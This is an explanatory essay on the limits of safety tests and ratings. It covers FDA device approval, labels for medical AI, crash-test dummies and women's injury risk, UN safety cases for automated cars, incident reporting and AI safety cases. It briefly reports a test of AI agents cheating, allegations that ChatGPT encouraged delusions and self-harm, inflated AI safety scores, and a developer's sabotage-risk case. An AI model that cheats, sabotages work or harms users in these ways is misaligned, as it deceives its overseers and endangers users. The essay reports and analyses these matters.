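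Doctors report understanding device approval even less than drug approval. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed 509 internists, cardiologists and oncologists for *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices* (2024). While 41% reported at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs, only 17% did for devices. About 90% thought trials should assign patients to treatments at random, and more than 70% thought trials should be blinded, so that people do not know who gets which treatment. One of the researchers told OncLive in an interview about the survey, *Physician expectations regarding the FDA approval process may differ from reality*, that device trials are very rarely blinded.

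The FDA "clears" many medical devices without a new clinical trial if the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A doctor who takes clearance as proof of a rigorous trial could easily assume that the trial included patients like their own.

Doctors are not entirely to blame, because the facts can be hard to find. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in *New cancer drug approvals* that the FDA told clinicians about fewer than half of the important uncertainties in trials of new cancer drugs.

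### Does stating a test's limits change anyone's choice?

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The patients chose which version they would trust more and which they would rather use. The table gives the change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

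| Difference between the labels | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | +19 | +13 |
| High instead of low accuracy | +17 | +15 |
| Doctor's oversight mentioned | +16 | +18 |
| Benefit over usual care mentioned | +14 | +16 |
| External instead of internal validation | +3 | +4 |

The last row comes closest to a test's scope. In internal validation, developers test a system on patients from the same source as those used to build it, while external validation uses patients from elsewhere. The difference matters a great deal for whether the system will work on a new patient, but it barely affected these choices. Perhaps people did not care, or could not tell from the label why it mattered.

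In a second experiment, mentioning approval doubled people's odds of agreeing more strongly that a label gave them all the information they needed. Approval may therefore make people less inclined to ask about limits. The type of validation had no detectable effect on whether the label seemed complete.

Bracic and colleagues included a more direct warning, that developers had trained the AI on "a disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset". People chose visits with this warning about as often as visits with no information about the data, but evidence of representative data made a visit 12 points more likely to be chosen. If people had assumed the data was good when told nothing about it, the warning should have made them choose those visits less often. They may instead have taken the missing information as a bad sign, or not understood the warning.

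Disclaimers about legal status also seem to convey little. Craven (2026), in *Study*, describes a survey of 1,597 people who had had cancer. They read that an imaginary drug had only conditional approval, for a limited population, and that the FDA might withdraw it at short notice. 56% believed that clinical trials had extensively tested whether the drug worked, and 12% believed they had not. The researchers did not survey a group without the disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have helped a little. But it did not mention weaker evidence, so readers had to infer that.

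Plain statements about gaps in the evidence do better. Cherla, in *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, asked 1,105 US adults whether they would take an imaginary lung cancer drug, gave each of them one fact about such a gap, and asked again. The share willing to take it fell from 67% to 57%. The largest drop, 15 points, came from learning that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours, not to help people live longer or feel better. Some people were told about an exclusion, that researchers had not studied the drug in patients of the same race and ethnicity as the woman in the study's scenario, and their willingness fell by under 12 points.

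Some of that drop may come from people answering inconsistently when asked the same question twice. The published odds ratio implies that about 167 people changed from willing to unwilling and 56 changed the other way. A warning seems unlikely to make anyone more willing, so those 56 were probably just inconsistent. They were 16% of the 360 people who were unwilling at first. If the 745 willing people were equally inconsistent, 116 of the 167 would have switched anyway, and the warnings would have changed the minds of only about 51 people, or 5% of the total.

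In *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* (2011), Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin randomly assigned nearly 3,000 US adults to read a short explanation or none. Among those told that a cholesterol drug may improve a blood test without preventing heart attacks, 71% chose the drug that was known to prevent them, compared with 59% of those given no explanation. Telling people that new drugs may have side effects nobody has found yet raised the share choosing an older heartburn drug from 34% to 53%.

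So stating a limit plainly can change choices by 10 to 20 points when the limit bears directly on the decision. All of these studies used hypothetical choices, and a frightened patient with a trusted doctor may respond differently. No comparable experiment appears to exist for the limits of car safety tests.

### AI scores in announcements and headlines

AI companies usually announce a model with a chart of benchmark scores and put the test conditions in footnotes or a long technical document. Press reports shorten the result further. Faisal's article about Gray Swan's cheating test was headlined "OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals". A reader of that headline could easily assume the result applies to everything an agent does, although the test covered 25 scenarios.

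Nobody seems to have published an experiment on what the public takes an AI benchmark score or safety grade to mean. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* reports the closest evidence, from interviews about labels for medical AI. Several patients trusted a system because its stated accuracy seemed high, and one set a minimum of 75%. Others wanted to know what happens when the system is wrong. An accuracy of 75% could be excellent or useless, depending on the task and on which cases the developer counted.

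A safety score can also mislead by measuring general capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. If a safety benchmark had a correlation of 0.8 with capability, for example, capability would account for 64% of the variation in its scores (0.8²). A company could therefore raise a model's safety scores by making it more capable, and present this as progress on safety.

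Users still benefit when a model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. But the company would probably have made that improvement anyway, and it is poor evidence about dangers that do not shrink as models become more capable. The models in the study are also old now. In Gray Swan's cheating test, Gemini 4 Neon's rate was ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's, although both are among the most capable models. This suggests that the test measures more than general capability.

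### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI misled people by presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

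These are allegations, and the answer may depend on what an ordinary person takes "safe" to mean. Under US consumer protection law, even a literally true claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A parent may take "safe for teenagers" to mean that the chatbot will never encourage self-harm, while a developer may mean that it rarely did so in tests. A survey of parents who had read OpenAI's statements would help a court more than another benchmark score.

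### The case for a simple label

Some buyers act on simple ratings. Several people in NHTSA's 2008 groups would not buy a car with fewer than four stars, though others had never used the ratings. NHTSA surveyed 774 likely new-car buyers in October 2009 and found that safety ratings were important to them but did not decide the final purchase for most. A buyer who spends only a few minutes on safety is unlikely to read about test conditions such as light levels and impact points.

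More detail can also drive readers away. According to Cherla, the FDA has resisted adding to drug information because it fears overwhelming patients and doctors. In Zhu and colleagues' study, people found a label too mentally demanding 27% of the time, although the labels were short and most of the participants had university degrees. Warnings can do harm if they put people off a product that would help them. For example, a driver who reads that automatic braking may fail in the dark might turn it off and lose its protection during the day as well.

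A short label can still include the facts that matter. Schwartz and Woloshin designed a "drug facts box", a small table that shows how people did on a drug and on a placebo. WMUK (2014) reports an experiment with two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. About 30% of people chose the better drug after seeing advertisements, compared with 68% after seeing the boxes.

A limit that every car shares, such as the lack of track tests in fog, does not help a buyer choose between them. It matters to the driver when fog comes down, so a warning would be more useful on the dashboard than on the window sticker. A limit that differs between cars belongs on the sticker. If one car brakes for pedestrians in the dark and another does not, separate check marks for day and night would show the difference in very little space.

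## What brings an excluded case back into view?

Pressure to broaden a safety test usually comes from injury records, independent retests, accidents, lawsuits or legislators. Few buyers who misread a safety rating ask for a broader test.

Injury records can bring an excluded group into a test fairly quickly when the right test equipment already exists. In 2003, NHTSA found that smaller people, who are more often women, were more likely than mid-sized men to suffer serious injuries in side crashes. In 2009, it began requiring a small female dummy in the driver's seat for a test in which the car hits a pole sideways. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, NHTSA wanted carmakers to fit side airbags that would protect shorter people too. A later NHTSA study found that women's extra risk of death was close to zero in cars with side airbags.

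Independent testers can find a gap by crashing cars that already have good ratings, as IIHS did on the passenger side. IIHS has also put a small dummy in the back seat for a frontal test. Carscoops' *NHTSA's Crash Test Dummies Need To Be Updated, Gov Watchdog Finds* reports that only four of 13 vehicles with the top rating kept it once the rating included the rear passenger.

Accidents also lead regulators to add excluded cases to tests, but only after people have been hurt. Early airbags killed some small people who sat close to them, and NHTSA added small female dummies partly for that reason.

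Lawsuits can force a company to reveal what it knew. Litigation over the ASR hip implant showed that Johnson & Johnson had estimated internally in 2011 that nearly 40% of the implants would fail within five years. But companies also sue to narrow what a protocol covers, as carmakers did over the federal braking standard.

Legislators can set deadlines and order reviews. In 2021, Congress ordered GAO to review crash test dummies and told NHTSA to finish updating its ratings. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 carmakers met the criteria of the new pedestrian injury test for model year 2027.

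### Which people the dummies represent

A realistic female dummy has taken much longer. NHTSA's crash tests use dummies of only two adult sizes, a mid-sized man weighing about 172 pounds (78 kg) and a small woman weighing about 108 pounds (49 kg). The female dummy is 4 feet 11 inches (150 cm) tall, and its size was chosen so that only about one American woman in 20 would be smaller. The average American woman now weighs 161 pounds (73 kg), much closer to the male dummy's weight. No dummy in these tests represents people with obesity, who make up more than 40% of US adults.

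The seats matter as well as the sizes. In NHTSA's ratings, the dummies sit as follows:

| Crash | Driver's seat | Other dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | mid-sized man | small woman in the front passenger seat |
| Side, struck by a barrier | mid-sized man | small woman in the back |
| Side, into a pole | small woman | none |

The binding US standards put the small female dummy in the driver's seat more often, including in frontal crash tests. Euro NCAP introduced a full-width frontal test in 2015 with small female dummies in the driver's seat and the back, but the adult dummies in its offset frontal and side tests represented mid-sized men. The UN's full-width frontal regulation puts a male dummy in the driver's seat and a small female dummy beside it.

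NHTSA told GAO that the male dummy represents average adults of both sexes and the small female dummy represents smaller adults and older children. It considered this the best way to cover many body sizes without paying for more tests. The approach assumes that a car that protects both sizes also protects everyone in between, but passing both tests does not guarantee this. Many people also weigh more than either dummy. NHTSA tests the small female dummy with the seat fully forward and the male dummy with the seat at its midpoint, but research has found that most people sit in neither position.

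The female dummy is also essentially a scaled-down man. It lacks most of the features that typically distinguish women's bodies from men's, such as wider hips and a lower centre of gravity, which affect how a seat belt fits. The criteria for converting its measurements into injury risks come largely from tests on male bodies.

These tests also lack a dummy modelled on a woman of average size. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026), Astrid Linder, Anders Kullgren and Mats Svensson tested one alongside an average male dummy in simulated rear crashes at 16 km/h. They chose seats from two cars, the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4, that had protected men's and women's necks differently in real crashes. The two dummies moved noticeably differently in the same seats. Two seats are too few to show how well such tests predict injuries, but the results suggest that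 a male dummy cannot represent an average woman.

### Are women hurt more, or in worse crashes?

To find out whether the dummies explain women's injuries, researchers have to separate the effect of women's bodies from the effect of the crashes they are in. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that more than 20% of men in its data crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of women. Men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle in front-to-side and front-to-rear crashes, and the driver of the striking vehicle is less likely to be hurt.

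When comparing women's and men's risk of death, researchers can use deaths among front-seat passengers to account for crash severity. Suppose that when a woman drives with a male passenger beside her, 110 drivers die for every 100 passengers, and that when both are men, 95 drivers die for every 100 passengers. The women's risk is then 110/95 of the men's, or about 16% higher, and differences between their cars largely cancel out.

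NHTSA used this method, among others, in a 2013 study of crashes since 1975. It estimated that a woman was 17% more likely to die than a man of the same age in a similar crash. In *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*, Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap fell from 19.9% in cars from model years 1960 to 1999 to 2.9% in those from 2015 to 2020. The second estimate has a margin of error of 9.8 points, so the gap in the newest cars could be zero or more than 12%. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* reports a gap of 4.7% for belted 25-year-old drivers in crashes from 2010 to 2020, which is also too small to distinguish from zero.

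The gap in injuries is larger, and researchers disagree more about it. In 2019, researchers at the University of Virginia reported that belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than belted men in frontal crashes. They accounted for crash severity, the person's age, height and body mass index, and the car's model year, but not the car's type or weight.

Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, also tried to remove those differences. They first found that in frontal crashes, women were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to have a serious one, such as a collapsed lung. They then kept only crashes in which an airbag had gone off and a mismatch between vehicles was unlikely to have mattered. Women still had 2.2 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, but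 their odds of a serious injury other than to the arms and legs were practically the same as men's (odds ratio 0.98).

IIHS concludes that much of the gap between women and men comes from differences in their vehicles and crashes, which a new dummy would not change. That is probably right, but the odds ratio of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1.7, so women's odds could be up to 70% higher than men's, which is nearly the University of Virginia's figure.

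The largest recent analysis is from NHTSA. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, combined 22 years of US crash investigations. They compared 25 kinds of injury in six categories of crash, which made 150 comparisons, and controlled for up to 22 other factors, including vehicle type and the two vehicles' relative weight. Women had significantly higher odds in 39 comparisons and men in none. If sex made no difference, we would expect chance to produce about four significant results against women. The table gives women's odds relative to men's, with an asterisk for statistically significant results:

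| Worst injury | Frontal crashes | Front, side and rear crashes together | Rollovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 1.46* | 1.39* | 1.55* |
| Serious or worse | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.61* |
| Severe or worse | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Fatal | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.05 |

Outside rollovers, the gap shrinks as injuries get worse, as IIHS had found. One weakness of the data is that about 68% of the people lacked at least one piece of information, and the researchers filled in the missing values using similar records.

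Controlling for more factors can also hide part of the problem. A short driver sits closer to the pedals, and a small dummy is supposed to reveal the effect of that. If researchers adjust for height, they may remove that effect from the results. This may not have mattered much here, since NHTSA reports that height had no significant association with 86% of the injuries studied.

Another way to reduce differences between vehicles is to study only one type. *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, by an IIHS researcher, used records from 13 states on belted SUV drivers in head-on crashes. Women were 17% more likely than men to be seriously injured or killed. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, they were 11% more likely, a difference that could be due to chance.

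Differences in vehicles and crashes explain much of the gap in serious injuries between women and men, but not women's higher risk of leg injury. Even in IIHS's restricted sample, women were more than two and a half times as likely as men to have a moderate leg injury. In NHTSA's 2026 study, women's odds of a foot or ankle injury in a frontal crash were 128% higher than men's. The dummies in NHTSA's tests have no sensors in their lower legs, so a car could be dangerous for women's ankles and still get five stars.

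### The THOR-05F dummy in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA plans to replace its current small female dummy in frontal tests with the THOR-05F, whose shape and response come from data on women. The new dummy has more sensors, including some in the lower legs. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the first three prototypes to 2015–2018. Evaluation lasted until 2022, and the agency then spent two years redesigning the chest.

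The dummy had to be redesigned because the prototype broke. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) reports that the prototype survived six full vehicle crashes in the front seats, but simulated crashes in the back seat at 56 km/h damaged its chest and sensors. The improved version was undamaged in the same test. NHTSA then ran more than 570 tests to check that its results were consistent, and found no problems. Some of the delay was justified, because a dummy that breaks or gives inconsistent results cannot be used to compare cars fairly.

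GAO found that NHTSA had known about women's greater risks for at least two decades but had no comprehensive plan to deal with them. NHTSA agreed to write one and published its *Advanced Anthropomorphic Test Devices Development and Implementation Plan* (2024). By contrast, the pole test became a requirement only six years after the 2003 finding.

In November 2025, NHTSA released the design specifications for a female crash test dummy, so carmakers can buy it and start testing. The dummy is not yet part of any official test, and the U.S. Department of Transportation still has to issue a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gives 2027 or 2028 as the earliest expected use in new car tests. As of its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA was still working on the criteria for converting measurements into injury risks and on how to seat the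 dummy, and it planned more crash tests with current cars. The matching dummy for side crashes is further behind, because its pelvic bones did not stay in place and its chest did not respond enough like a person's.

IIHS is not waiting for the new dummy, the THOR-05F. A spokesperson told Newsday that its researchers were confident the current dummies were "doing a good job", and its *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* recommends considering other tools for a wider range of bodies and crashes. Computer models are one option, and NHTSA is helping to develop a model of an average-sized woman. This would fill a gap left by the THOR-05F, which is as small as the dummy it replaces.

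### An argument in place of a list

A regulator can also require the manufacturer to argue that its product is safe, then monitor the product after release. The UN's rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, do both. They consist of a regulation for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and a parallel text that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US.

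The argument, called a safety case, breaks a broad claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A manufacturer might claim that its car can handle roadworks and support this with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the requirement to use all three kinds of test. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer also needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life.

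UN Regulation 157 has specific rules for a car that cuts in. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records Japan's representative explaining that the new rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer can ignore any situation that a fixed list of tests leaves out, but a safety case requires it to explain why the situations it chose are enough.

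The rules leave much of the judgement to the assessor. Draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests judging coverage by the driving environment, the skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. It acknowledges that none of these alone can prove that coverage is sufficient. In its proposed wording for tests of how the car responds when it can no longer drive normally, the European Commission asks manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

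The assessor also runs some confirmatory tests, which may go beyond the conditions the car was designed for. But under the guidance, the assessor chooses these tests partly based on the scenarios in the manufacturer's safety case. If the manufacturer has overlooked a danger, the assessor may well overlook it too.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An assessor could reduce the risk of missing dangers by listing them independently before reading the manufacturer's case.

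Definitions can also exclude cases. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Experts replied that the rules already listed animal behaviour among the things a car may have to handle. Some asked whether the proposed definition would require cars to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

### Reports that never arrive

Manufacturers must monitor and report how their cars perform after release, and the cars must record safety-relevant data. The draft guidance sets thresholds for the "critical occurrences" that manufacturers must report. If near-misses meet those thresholds, monitoring could reveal some hard cases before anyone is hurt.

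With medical devices, much depends on reporting. In the US, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one. Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

In 1986, GAO found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones. That figure is out of date because Congress made hospital reporting compulsory in 1990, but some reports still arrive late. A 2025 *BMJ* study by Everhart and colleagues found that about 9% of manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022 arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

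Some failures never produce a report because nobody notices them. A nurse who sees a normal pulse oximeter reading has no reason to suspect that the patient lacks oxygen. Reports also do not show how many people used a device without trouble, so they cannot provide a failure rate. The joint registry that revealed problems with the ASR hip could provide one because it recorded successful implants as well as failed ones.

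Under-reporting also increases the number of people harmed before anyone acts. If a regulator investigates after five reports and one injury in ten leads to a report, about 50 people will have been hurt by then.

### How many uses without a failure are enough?

Suppose a product has had no failures in n uses. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%, which gives

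p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". After 3,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If people report only a share r of failures, the limit rises to 3/(rn). The table shows how many uses without a reported failure are needed:

| Rate to rule out | All failures reported | One in ten reported | One in 100 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
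| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take five years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to nearly 400 million miles.

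The rule covers only the mix of situations that occurred, so a million miles in dry weather don't show how a car handles rain. Rare hard cases take even longer to test. Suppose a car meets a wrong-way driver once in 10,000 trips. To show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those encounters, the manufacturer would need 3,000 of them, or 30 million trips. The manufacturer could stage 3,000 encounters on a test track much sooner, but only if someone had thought to test them. A major software update can also make the earlier miles less relevant.

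Monitoring is good at finding common failures that people notice, but it is a poor way to prove that rare ones do not happen. Manufacturers can learn faster from near-misses, which are more frequent than crashes, but they have to assume that both have similar causes.

### What AI developers have adopted

By late 2026, several AI developers were using forms of safety case. Google DeepMind committed in September 2025 to reviewing safety cases before releasing models that reach its capability thresholds. In October 2025, Anthropic published a detailed argument that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR reviewed the argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduced safety cases along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. In these arrangements the developer decides whether its own argument is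 good enough, whereas a carmaker in a country that requires vehicle approval must convince an authority.

An AI safety case can also leave out what its authors overlooked. OpenAI underestimated the model before the Hugging Face break-in, and a safety case it wrote then would probably have contained the same error.

Developers have adopted some incident reporting too, partly because of new rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents, and must do so within ten days if they suspect a model was involved in a death. A California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. Both rules depend on someone noticing the incident and connecting it to the model.

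AI companies have an advantage over device makers because they can often check a random sample of conversations without waiting for complaints. But a sample of 30,000 conversations with no serious failure would show only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the service handled a billion conversations a day, it could still have up to 100,000 serious failures daily. Developers cannot sample conversations when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.
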